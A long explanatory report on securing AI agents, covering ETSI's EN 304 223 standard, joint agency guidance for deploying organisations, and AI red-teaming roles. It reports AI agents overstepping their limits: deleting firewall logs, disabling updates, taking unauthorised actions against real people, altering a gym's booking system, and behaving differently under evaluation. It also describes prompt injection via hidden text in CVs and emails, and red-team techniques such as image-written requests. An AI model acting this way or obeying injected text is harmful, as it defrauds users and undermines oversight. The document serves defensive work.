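There is a decent case for leaving out a fixed threshold, because attacks change so quickly that it might be obsolete within a year, and a rate that is fine for one use is reckless for another. In ETSI's guide, for example, indirect prompt injection is a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment and a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. The problem is that the deploying organisation rates the risk itself. Under provision 5.1.3-1.3, it chooses its controls according to considerations that include their cost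 and its own "corporate risk tolerance". In recruitment, much of the harm falls on honest applicants who lose their place in the list, and their risk tolerance isn't considered.

Public descriptions of the standard have been less careful than its text. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* quotes Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible ETSI committee, as saying that organisations can now have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. Anyone deciding whether to let software send emails to candidates should rely on provision 5.1.3-4 rather than on that assurance.

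### Where the warnings end up

When the developers can't resolve a threat, the model company warns the software firm, which warns the employer, which warns the recruiters. Each recipient can usually do less about the threat than the one before, and a recruiter who can't see the white text can do little except distrust the list.

This looks like a way of shifting blame to the people least able to bear it. The agencies behind the 2023 guidelines had argued that users lack the visibility and expertise to deal with such risks, yet they relied on informing those same users as a last resort. They described users as "accepting" the risk, which seems to overstate how much choice a recruiter has when an employer selects the software.

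The best defence of the scheme is that the employer needs the developer's warning, since the employer decides how much a fooled assistant can do. The developer must also do more than send a warning. Provision 5.4.1-1.1 requires it to have plans to mitigate risks, particularly where it can't provide an update. Passing the warning from developer to employer therefore makes good sense. Passing it on to recruiters helps only if the employer also gives them a way to act on it, such as a tool that shows them the text the assistant read.

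Read literally, the standard gives the other applicants no role. They don't use the system, and although the fifth role, "affected entities", seems meant for them, ETSI defines it as individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output, which excludes rejected applicants. This wording, which also appears in the UK Code, is probably a drafting slip, because provision 5.3.1-3 recommends that developers and deploying organisations support affected entities after an incident. Even if the slip were corrected, support for applicants would only be recommended, and the standard would give them no right to be told that someone had manipulated the ranking. Data protection law may give them more, and ETSI notes that every party can have duties under that law too.

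### Open models, and firms with more than one role

ETSI acknowledges that some of the developers' duties are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models. Under provision 5.2.2-2, a developer that offers customers access to its model over a network connection must limit attacks through that connection, for instance by capping the number of queries. The guide marks such caps as not applicable to a model that anyone can download, since people run it on their own computers, where the developer can't count queries. The developer can't recall old copies either. For customers stuck on an outdated version, the guide gives the example of recommending sandboxing, which means running the model in isolation from other systems.

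Developers must release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a recipient check that nobody has altered a file. This duty suits open models better than some others do, because hashes are most useful when a model is distributed through public download sites. The guide treats hashes as irrelevant for a chatbot that only calls someone else's model.

If the software firm had built its assistant on a downloaded model, the firm, which is itself a developer, would take on most of the duties that the model's creator couldn't perform. It would have to re-run evaluations on the model before using it. The employer would also have a duty, because a deploying organisation that chooses a poorly documented model or component must be able to justify the choice in writing and must share the justification with its users, in this case the recruiters. Few recruiters would probably read it, but having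 to write it may deter some employers from choosing such a model.

An employer could also build the assistant itself, which would make it developer, deploying organisation and data custodian at once. The warning about unresolved threats would then pass between its own departments, or the same person might write and receive it. One test might well serve as both the developer's and the deploying organisation's. Independent testers would matter most here, but provision 5.2.5-2.1 only recommends them. On the other hand, such a firm knows both how the model fails and what it is allowed to access, and it can't blame a supplier for the assistant's permissions. Whether this arrangement is safer probably depends on whether the firm employs anyone who understands prompt injection.

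The boundaries between roles also produce some odd results. A consultancy that installs the assistant for the employer under contract counts as a deploying organisation, so the consultancy and the employer might both have to keep the same logs. A reseller that neither develops nor deploys the assistant is probably outside the UK government's Code on AI, although the government expects its general codes on software and on cyber governance to apply.

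### What cloud companies leave to their customers

The software firm probably runs its assistant on a cloud company's computers, and the standard has no separate role for the cloud company. Cloud companies publish their own shared-responsibility models, which list the security tasks they perform and those they leave to the customer. The division usually follows the layers of the technology, with the company looking after the buildings, machines and basic software, and the customer looking after its data, user accounts and settings. A company that supplies a finished application takes on more of the layers, but the customer generally remains responsible for its data and accounts.

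The standard divides many of these duties the same way. The employer, as the customer, handles logging and the last round of testing, and has a say in the permissions. The two approaches differ on hidden instructions. A CV is the customer's data, and the permission to send email is the customer's setting, so a division by layers tends to leave both with the employer. But instructions hidden in a CV are dangerous only because the model may obey them, and the model is in the provider's layer. ETSI divides this task by access instead. Under provision 5.2.1-4.1, developers, data custodians and deploying organisations must all check and clean the data and inputs they can access when they design the system, so the model company can't leave the CV entirely to the employer.

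One advantage of a list by layers is that most tasks have a single owner. By contrast, more than a third of the standard's provisions name both developers and deploying organisations, joined by "and", "or" or "and/or". The provision on permissions is one of these. If the software firm ships the assistant with access to the whole mailbox and the employer never narrows it, an auditor would have trouble deciding which of them had broken the rule.

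In 2023 the agencies asked providers to make the most secure setting the default. They also asked them to state clearly to users "which aspects of security they are responsible for", which amounts to asking every provider for a shared-responsibility model. The UK Code and the standard contain neither request, although both repeat, almost word for word, the second half of the sentence about responsibilities, which covers being open about where and how users' data is stored and used. Restoring the two requests would do much to clarify the shared provisions and would take developers little effort, since they already know which settings they ship.

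The parties currently have to settle the division by contract. Provision 5.2.2-6 recommends that contracts with cloud companies support the standard's requirements. In the guide's example, a chatbot's developers ask their model provider for contractual commitments on encryption, data retention and the use of customer data for training. When the provider refuses, they move to a competitor that already offers such terms. A large customer can do this, but a small employer that buys the same assistant as thousands of others will mostly have to accept the vendor's terms.

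The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry association, covers only firms that develop, train and distribute the models on which others build. ETSI puts such a firm in the same category as the maker of the recruitment assistant, although the maker usually can't retrain the model. ETSI also now has a separate specification, TS 104 033, for the computing platforms that host AI, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). It prohibits remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts, and calls for platforms to keep customers who share the same chips apart and to detect attacks on running models. Better platforms would make it harder to steal the software firm's model or tamper with its logs, but would do nothing about the CV, which the assistant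 receives as a legitimate document.

### Who follows the standard, and whether anyone has to

ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse EN 304 223 or publish it as a national standard, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's version has been valid since 31 December 2025, Slovenia's followed in January 2026 and Serbia's at the end of March. Adoption means that a standards body has put the document in its catalogue, and doesn't oblige any company to follow it. The Estonian catalogue lists no directives or regulations connected with the standard.

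There is less evidence on what companies do with the standard. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 firms that sell AI security in the UK, about half of those the government could identify. Of the firms surveyed, 92% had heard of the UK Code, 86% had heard of the ETSI standard, and half referred to the documents when creating or selling their services.

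Those figures probably overstate how well known the standard is. Security vendors have a commercial reason to know about it, and the researchers prompted them with its name. The survey also ran from late November 2025 to the end of January 2026, so some respondents answered before ETSI adopted the final text and may have been thinking of the earlier specification. More importantly, the survey covered vendors, not employers like the one in the example, who have the duties to log, test and limit permissions.

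The UK government promised in January 2025 to update its Code to mirror the ETSI standard, which it helped create, but has been slow to do so. In early 2026 the trade association techUK expected the change "soon" (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*), and in July DSIT still said it would happen "shortly". Because the two texts are so similar, the delay affects which document a buyer should cite more than what companies should do.

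A contract is one way to make a voluntary standard binding. Hall expects organisations to refer to EN 304 223 in procurement and in their requirements for suppliers. An employer that did so could hold the software firm to each "shall" and could also make some of the "shoulds" obligatory. Sharing test results would be a good "should" to start with. The parties would still need a way to check compliance. ETSI's guide does not cover verification, but ETSI was developing a companion document on conformity assessment when techUK wrote.

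The other way is legislation. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) describes how Australia based its mandatory rules for internet-connected consumer devices on an older ETSI standard, EN 303 645. Those rules have applied to manufacturers and suppliers since 4 March 2026. A legislature could base rules on the AI standard in the same way, though it would have to choose its provisions carefully. A court can easily decide whether a company published a disclosure policy or kept logs, but it would struggle to decide whether a system can "withstand" an attack. The EU AI Act already places its own duties on providers and deployers, whether or not they follow the ETSI standard.

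In DSIT's survey, 51% of AI security firms thought that legislation would noticeably encourage them to expand their services, while 70% cited demand from clients. For now, then, the standard's practical effect depends in large part on buyers. The software firm has a commercial reason to follow it if enough employers ask about it before they connect the assistant to their email.

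## What a deploying organisation has to do

A company with 100 staff that manages rented flats might want an AI agent to handle its shared inbox. The agent would read the messages, answer routine ones, book repairs and enter invoices in the accounts system. Tenants use the inbox to report repairs and contractors use it to send quotes and invoices, but anyone who knows the address can write to it. The company can't retrain the model or stop it from sometimes following instructions hidden in an email. It can decide whether to use the agent at all, what the agent can access, and what staff do after someone has fooled it.

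The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the fullest official advice on those decisions, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with the UK's NCSC, the US agencies CISA and the National Security Agency, and the cyber security centres of Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. For the property company, the work involves roughly eight steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
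|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use AI | The task, and the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools | A decision to go ahead, narrow the task or drop it, and a named owner |
| List systems | Purchase records, account settings, what staff actually use | A register of agents, with the data, tools and passwords each one has |
| Model threats | The register and public catalogues of attacks | A ranked list of likely attacks, with a safeguard for each |
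| Cut access | Every permission the agent has | Fewer permissions, and rules for when they apply |
| Test | The ranked attacks and a copy of the system | Success rates for this set-up, and a decision on how much to release |
| Log | A description of normal behaviour | A record linking each action to the text that prompted it, and alerts |
| Rehearse a response | An imagined attack and the people on duty | A plan that staff have practised, and an off switch that works |
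| Keep a fallback | Earlier versions, backups, staff who know the work | A way to undo damage and keep the service running |

### Deciding whether the task can tolerate the risk

To picture the worst case, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the system can use. If the agent only drafts replies for staff to send, the attacker gets to write a bad draft, which somebody may notice. If the agent can change a contractor's bank details, the attacker can redirect that contractor's payments. The company could live with a few bad drafts a year, but it should probably leave bank details to people. (Marcus Comiter proposed making this judgement a formal suitability test in 2019.)

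The agencies are stricter. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and starting with a small, clearly defined one. They also advise never giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and suggest considering whether to simplify or drop a repetitive process instead of automating it. An online repair form with tick boxes, for instance, would handle many tenants' requests without a model processing text written by strangers.

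Taken literally, this advice rules out much of what companies want agents for. Even a repairs inbox contains tenants' addresses and sometimes details of their health. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey and interview study of people who build working agents, found that 69% of the agents surveyed retrieve confidential data. The agencies don't set a threshold for "low-risk", but they recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. That seems more practical than classifying whole tasks. Filing a repair request would count as low-risk, but approving an invoice wouldn't.

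Many organisations don't ask about security when they buy software. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 22% of UK businesses considered cyber security to a large extent when they bought software. Another 38% said that it wasn't a major concern and that they bought from established companies. Raising a concern doesn't always change the decision. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business said the company had bought a new customer database even after the interviewee pointed out that it didn't support multi-factor authentication.

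### Listing systems and what they connect to

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, keeping a register of all agents, and regularly checking it against the agents that are running. Any agent missing from the register should get no access. This last rule matters most because it gives whoever installs an agent a reason to register it.

The register also has to list the connections between systems. The property company's agent links an inbox that anyone can write to with an accounts system that pays people, and neither system looks dangerous by itself. The register also has to include tools from other companies, with their version numbers. Models choose tools by reading their descriptions, and the agencies warn that models pick persuasively described tools more often. Attackers can also publish a malicious tool under a name close to that of a real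 one.

A register of company agents won't show when an employee pastes tenants' emails into a chatbot on a personal account. Security specialists call this "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) recommends special care over it, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) offers a detector for unapproved agents on company computers. Many organisations would have to build a register from scratch, since only 29% of businesses in the DSIT survey, and 59% of medium-sized ones, had a list of their critical assets.

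### Modelling threats

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how, and what they would gain. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario. The right-hand column applies them to the property company.

| Risk | The agencies' scenario | At the property company |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that it uses, and approves payments | An attacker takes over the agent's calendar tool and reaches the invoices through it |
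| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions granted at start-up, so an attacker who controls a scheduling component can keep using them | The agent can still open a landlord's files after the landlord has left |
| Behaviour | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them | A repair request also asks the agent to close other tenants' requests, and it does |
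| Structural | Agents pass tasks and errors to each other until one selects a malicious tool and spreads its instructions | The inbox agent accepts a false quote, and a booking agent treats it as approved |
| Accountability | Several agents together make a mistake over a payment or a record, and nobody can tell which one caused it | A contractor goes unpaid, and staff can't find out why |

These categories overlap, so they are more useful for prompting questions than for sorting risks. An instruction hidden in an email exploits the agent's behaviour, but the agent's privileges determine how much damage the attack can do. Accountability risks make an attack harder to investigate, but not more likely. The agencies also include failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent that turns off security updates because its goal is to avoid restarts.

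For specific attacks, the agencies refer organisations to OWASP's lists and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They acknowledge that both focus on language models and may miss attacks that only work on agents. A threat model also goes out of date when someone connects a new tool. But the usual failure is not assessing risk at all. In the DSIT survey, only 30% of businesses, and 62% of medium-sized ones, had done any cyber security risk assessment in the previous year.

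### Matching access to whoever wrote the text

The most useful rule for cutting access, from Willison and Bista's discussion, is that a model's access should drop to that of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

Suppose a manager asks her email assistant what appointments she has tomorrow. The assistant has read only her words, so it can open her calendar. She then asks it to summarise an email from a stranger. The stranger can't open her calendar, read her other mail or send messages in her name, so once the assistant has loaded the email, it can't do those things either. It can still show her a summary. If the email contains hidden instructions to forward last month's invoices, the assistant may well try, but the software around it will block the attempt.

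The rule has some consequences that are easy to miss:

- If the assistant reads texts by several people, it should be able to do only what every one of them could do.
- Its access should stay low for as long as the text remains in the model's working memory. To get full access back, the manager has to start a new session.
- The writer matters, not the sender. When a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the assistant should treat the text as the stranger's.

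The software must also identify who sent an email. In the DSIT survey, 12% of businesses said people had impersonated them or their staff in emails or online in the past year. If the company can't verify the sender, it should treat the email as coming from a stranger.

The rule determines most of the design of the property company's agent. A tenant may see her own tenancy record but not her neighbour's, so once the company has verified her email, the agent can look up only her record to answer her. She can ask for a plumber but can't book one at the company's expense, so the agent can put her request in a queue for staff to approve. Contractors can submit invoices but can't approve them, so when the agent reads one, it can submit the invoice but not approve it.

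The drawback is that staff still have to approve actions. According to The Record, the person who proposed the idea acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Many companies will want exceptions, such as automatic booking of repairs below £100. That may be reasonable if they set the limit in ordinary code and can afford the losses. Like the restrictive designs described earlier, the rule doesn't protect the model from manipulation, so a stranger's email can still get the assistant to describe a fake invoice as urgent and genuine.

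The agencies also recommend ways to make any remaining permissions less dangerous. Passwords and keys should expire when the job is done, the system should check permission at each request, and agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. In August 2026 the NCSC added interim advice, which it will replace with formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model, and to block an agent's network connections by default, allowing only the ones it needs.

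Access control tends to fail because limits are inconvenient. In the agencies' purchasing scenario, the organisation grants broad access to reduce friction and never reviews it. Most businesses already limit what people can access, and 73% of those in the DSIT survey restrict administrator rights to specific users. The teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* had often limited their agents in a similar way, for example by making them read-only, but had done little else about security because getting correct answers came first. A read-only agent cannot pay an invoice, but if it can read confidential files and open web addresses, it can leak data from those files by including it in an address.

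If an agent keeps a dangerous permission, the agencies want a person to approve each high-impact action, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Approval works badly if the approver sees only the agent's own account of what it is doing, because an attack can be hidden from the user, as in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The property company's approval screen should therefore show the payee, account number and amount directly from the accounts system.

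### Testing, then releasing a little at a time

The company can now test its agent against the attacks from its threat model, in a copy of the system that can't reach real tenants or money. The agencies recommend running the same prompt several times, because the model's response varies, and repeating the tests with different tools and levels of autonomy. Release should be gradual. The agent might draft replies about repairs for its first month, then send the routine ones itself, and go back to drafting if something goes wrong.

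A test that an AI system fails is more informative than one it passes. The agencies admit that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that models may behave differently when they are being evaluated. Small tests can also miss weaknesses. By the rule of thumb used earlier for browser attacks, an agent that resists all 100 test emails could still be fooled by about 3% of such emails. If an inbox receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, about 30 might then succeed.

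Test results also go out of date. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes how systems became brittle when providers updated the underlying models, so the company should repeat its test attacks after each update. Most organisations would be starting from scratch, because only 13% of businesses and 7% of charities in the DSIT survey had done any penetration testing (hiring or assigning people to try to break in) in the previous year.

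### Logging

David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every use of a tool. This is hard to reconcile with the ETSI guide's advice against storing full prompts. For an inbox, the company can mostly avoid the conflict because it already keeps the emails. The log can record which message the agent was reading when it acted, without copying the text.

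The agencies warn that an agent's logs are long and repetitive, so important events are easy to miss. An attacker who works through a trusted agent leaves entries that look legitimate. As the firewall scenario shows, an agent may also delete the evidence if its permissions allow. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that logs be deleted only with a person's approval.

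In the DSIT survey, 48% of businesses and 80% of medium-sized ones used security monitoring tools or monitored user activity. Few of those tools will include a definition of normal behaviour for an agent, so someone at the company has to write down what is normal, for example that the inbox agent never opens more than one tenancy record per message, and set an alert for exceptions.

### Responding to an attack

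Suppose a company's AI agent receives an email that looks like a quote for a boiler repair but contains hidden instructions to change the bank details of the company's regular plumber. The agent tries to make the change, and the accounts system blocks it, which triggers an alert at six o'clock on a Friday evening.

In a blog post on the joint guidance, which New Business republished, the NCSC asks organisations to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems or data, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. It adds that these people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". An IT assistant who can switch off the agent but expects to get in trouble for it may well wait.

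In August, the NCSC gave more detailed advice on the off switch. It had seen a government-backed test in July in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions involving real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly, if necessary by cutting off the agent's network access and its connection to the model.

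At the property company, whoever is on duty should stop the agent and cancel its keys, since a copied key still works after the agent stops. They should then save the email and the logs, search the inbox for other messages with the same hidden text, and check everything the agent has done since the earliest of them arrived. An earlier request may have succeeded before the blocked one set off the alert.

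In a simple rehearsal, a manager sends the agent a harmless test email with hidden instructions, without warning the staff on duty, and times how long they take to stop the agent. In the DSIT survey, 25% of businesses and 57% of medium-sized ones had a formal incident response plan. A plan that covers ransomware may not specify who can switch off an AI agent.

### Recovering and falling back

The agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. They recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent, so that staff can return to one that behaved well, and designing agents to stop and ask a person when unsure. Backups, which 88% of businesses have, can restore a deleted file but cannot recall an email or a payment.

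In August, ABC News reported an incident that shows the difference, though no attacker was involved. An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and took another customer off a waiting list. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant couldn't undo the removal. The Australian agency responded by reminding organisations of the joint guidance. Delaying actions is an easy way to make them reversible. The property company could hold outgoing replies for ten minutes and delay any change to bank details until the next day.

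The other fallback is staff who can take over the agent's work. If the company cut the staff who used to answer the inbox when it bought the agent, no one will handle a tenant's burst pipe while the agent is off. Managers will then be reluctant to switch it off and keen to switch it on again. Before restarting it, the company should at least remove the permission that the attacker tried to use, because the developer may have no patch and the same attack could happen again.

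The agencies recommend that organisations define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies, and assign responsibility for errors the system causes. The NCSC's post adds that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access they granted, the safeguards and the consequences. An organisation therefore can't excuse damage by blaming the AI, but this principle doesn't settle how the property company should share the blame with a vendor whose default settings gave the agent access to bank details.

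### What organisations actually do

The first study of this question to attract wide attention was *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), by Kumar, Nyström, Lambert and colleagues, all from Microsoft. They interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. According to the introduction, 25 of the 28, or nearly nine in ten, lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The detailed findings give a similar proportion, 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer.

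Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that well-known machine learning toolkits were secure against such attacks. One organisation that used machine learning as a service said it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. The sample was small and left out start-ups. But it consisted mostly of large organisations in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, so the average organisation was probably less prepared.

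The best current figures come from the DSIT survey, which covered 2,112 UK businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. Among businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process of adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Of the businesses in these three groups, 24% said they had cyber security practices or processes in place to manage the risks from using AI, 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months and 31% had no plans to.

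The 24% slightly understates how prepared AI users are, because the group includes businesses that have yet to adopt AI. Businesses with such practices make up about 7% of all businesses (24% of 31%), so even if all of them had already adopted AI, only about 35% of adopters would have any practices. The wording is broad enough to include a one-line rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot, so the share that has done anything like the eight steps must be much smaller.

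Larger organisations with security specialists seem to be improving. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports on a World Economic Forum survey of 804 executives, academics and other cyber security leaders in 92 countries. Nearly twice as many as a year earlier had a process for assessing the security of AI tools. These respondents work on cyber security or lead organisations that care about it, so their answers are weak evidence about a property company with 100 staff. That company might never see the joint guidance, since only 1% of businesses in the DSIT survey named the NCSC when asked where they looked for cyber security advice.

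### The complaint about vendors, and the reply

Deploying organisations can fairly object that this advice makes them responsible for a product they can't inspect. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 agents. For 25, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, for 23 there was no information about third-party testing, and nine had no documented guardrails. Software suppliers also add AI features to products that a company already uses, sometimes switched on by default. The property company could turn down an AI agent after careful thought and later find that its email program has begun summarising every message. Nobody would have decided whether the risk was acceptable for that task, and the feature wouldn't be on the register.

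Developers can reasonably answer the complaint about inspection by saying that seeing inside the model wouldn't help much, because even the people who build these models can't reliably predict their behaviour from their weights. Test results are more useful, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish them in system cards. A customer can also attack its own copy of the product without knowing how it works, and only the customer knows what its emails look like. Full disclosure can also help attackers, since one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke failed more often once attackers knew how it worked.

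Developers who ship features switched on can point out that protections arrive the same way. Many small companies never change a setting, so they are safer if the vendor installs the more resistant model. An administrator can often turn off a feature that the company doesn't want.

The reply works better for companies that make models than for those that sell finished products. According to the *Index*, business platforms mostly treat safety as compliance and data security, and don't evaluate the agent itself. The property company would probably buy from one of these platforms, and a system card for the underlying model wouldn't show how often the finished agent, with its access to email and accounts, follows a hidden instruction. Kumar and colleagues suggested a compromise between secrecy and inspection, modelled on the secure facilities where Kaspersky and Huawei let visitors examine their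 source code. A company with 100 staff won't send inspectors to such a facility, though a government might.

The argument for installing protections automatically doesn't apply to switching on new features automatically. A vendor can install a better filter without asking and still leave anything that gives a model new access switched off until an administrator turns it on. Where vendors don't do this, the company has to check its settings after each major update and put every new AI feature through the same steps as a system it chose to buy.

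## Specialist staff and security vendors

Few property companies with 100 staff employ anyone who can test an AI agent by attacking it, restrict its permissions, or investigate an incident such as the agent trying to change a plumber's bank details. Larger organisations have begun to hire for each of these tasks, usually as AI red teamers, AI security engineers and incident responders. Employers use these titles loosely, and one person often does more than one of the jobs. Smaller organisations have to buy the skills as a few days of consultancy or as a product.

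### What the three jobs involve

AI red teamers attack a system on its owner's behalf, but attacking is only part of their job. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did AI red teaming or worked closely with it. One of them, a safety researcher, starts his day by reading about new AI techniques and threats. He then meets colleagues to plan tests, sets up a test environment, runs simulated attacks, analyses the results and writes a report suggesting fixes to the relevant departments.

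Other interviewees had narrower jobs. One, at a social media company, checked whether a comment-writing bot would use words from his assigned list. An outside expert tested a government bot against four to five thousand banned terms. Much of this work tests for harmful content rather than security, and more than half of the interviewees had done it for less than a year. The study is therefore better evidence of how employers organise red teaming than of how skilled attackers work.

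A red teamer hired by the property company for a week might spend the first day deciding what an attacker would want from the inbox agent, such as a changed bank account or a neighbour's tenancy record. They would spend the next two days writing emails to achieve this and sending each one many times, and the last two checking which successes can be reproduced and writing the report. Each finding needs the exact text, the version of the agent, how many tries succeeded out of the total, and what the attacker gained.

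The AI security engineer builds the safeguards that the red teamer tries to get past. In a typical week, the engineer might review a tool that the repairs team wants to connect, move a spending limit from the agent's instructions into ordinary code, adjust a filter that blocks too many real tenants, and rerun old attacks because the developer has updated the model. The engineer produces settings, code and automatic tests. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* lists five skills that often appear in advertisements for security staff with AI skills: Python, writing prompts and choosing what else the model sees, AI security, getting several agents and tools to work together, and keeping machine learning systems running.

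Between attacks, an incident responder runs rehearsals and checks that the logs would be good enough to explain an attack. After an attack, the responder stops the agent and reconstructs what happened. Help Net Security describes a new specialist, the AI forensics expert, who examines training data and prompt histories where other investigators would examine a copy of a hard disk. The investigation mainly produces a timeline that connects a piece of text to the actions that followed it, along with a list of everyone affected.

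This work differs from ordinary security work mainly because the results vary. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's AI red team notes that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. Harmful model outputs and prompt injections often aren't. If an email fools an agent on one run in twenty, a tester who tries it once will probably report that the agent is safe, and an engineer can't resolve the problem with a patch.

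Data scientists are used to results that vary, but they mostly try to make a model work well on typical inputs, while an attacker looks for the input on which it performs worst. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 participants and concluded that people who build machine learning systems had low awareness of security threats because their priority was getting the product to work.

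Much of the work of protecting AI systems is ordinary security. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an AI application that processed videos and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could have exploited it with a malicious video file to reach the company's internal systems. The owners updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network, without having to change the model.

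### Red teaming on a large scale

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. The team starts from the harm an attacker could do and works backwards to ways of causing it. For each attack, it records the system attacked, the person it imitated (such as a scammer or an ordinary user in distress), the techniques, the weakness and the impact.

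Simple methods often did as well as sophisticated ones. One image-reading model usually refused a forbidden request typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the request on a picture. In another operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to discover an application's internal functions. The team then planted text that got the application to write a program calling those functions, and ran the program to copy private user data. Testing the model alone would have missed most of that attack.

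The team eventually had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free program that generates attacks, sends them and scores the responses. People still choose the targets and design the more complicated attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models can judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cyber security.

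Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases but don't say how many weaknesses the team found or how many of them Microsoft fixed. The red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to address them. The account is therefore useful for understanding how a large programme works, but it is weak evidence of how much safer the programme made the products.

Public contests produce better figures on how often attacks succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, or about one in 29, got an agent to break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. In the later contest run by Gray Swan, Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, a similar proportion. No company could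 hire that many attackers, but the contestants attacked standard scenarios, and none of them tested whether a particular property company's agent would approve a false invoice.

### Whom the specialists should answer to

An organisation can put these specialists under its chief information security officer, in the team that builds its AI systems, or in a separate unit. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) points out that NIST's risk framework, the ISO 42001 management standard and the EU AI Act set out what an organisation must achieve, but not which team owns an incident or decides to go back to an earlier version. If nobody assigns the job, departments may try to avoid it. Some people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that each department thought another one should handle AI compliance, which they regarded as a distraction.

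The security chief usually already has people on call and the authority to disconnect a system at night. Attacks on AI also tend to pass through email, accounts and passwords, which the security team watches. One of the 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued that the vulnerability lies in the AI system, not the model, and that whoever deploys the system has to manage its security. However, security staff may not understand machine learning, as Kumar and colleagues found in 2020.

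The AI team understands the model and can change the design while changes are still easy to make. Red teaming often comes too late for that. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said it began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. A serious finding at that point delays the product, so managers have a reason not to want one. But testers who work closely with developers can start to think like them. One researcher said red teamers who know how a model was trained look for faults in the places its developers have already defended.

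A separate unit should be freer to deliver bad news, but being an outsider doesn't guarantee that freedom. Two of the testers who described the heaviest pressure worked for outside contractors. One said his boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the defenders should be allowed to win. The other's team paused the sensors feeding a weather prediction system, and furious leaders ordered the attacks to stop. Red teams also tend to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

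Where specialists formally sit in the organisation probably matters less than who can stop a test and who gets the report. It seems best to split the work, with engineers in the product teams, the security chief in command of incidents, and testers reporting to somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date. *SecMLOps* (2026) instead makes one role responsible for assessing security, monitoring and leading incident response. A small company may have no alternative, but that person will be judging their own work. The property company could at least have its hired tester send the report to a director as well as to whoever bought the agent.

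### Skills, training and the size of the shortage

The main official description of the skills is the NICE framework, a NIST catalogue of cyber security jobs and the knowledge they need. It lists AI security as a competency area, meaning a set of things to know, rather than a work role, which describes a job and its tasks. CISA's version of the definition covers securing AI against attack, keeping it contained, and reducing the threat from AI that is malicious or used maliciously. Specialists in prompt injection and specialists in AI-written phishing could therefore both claim the same competency.

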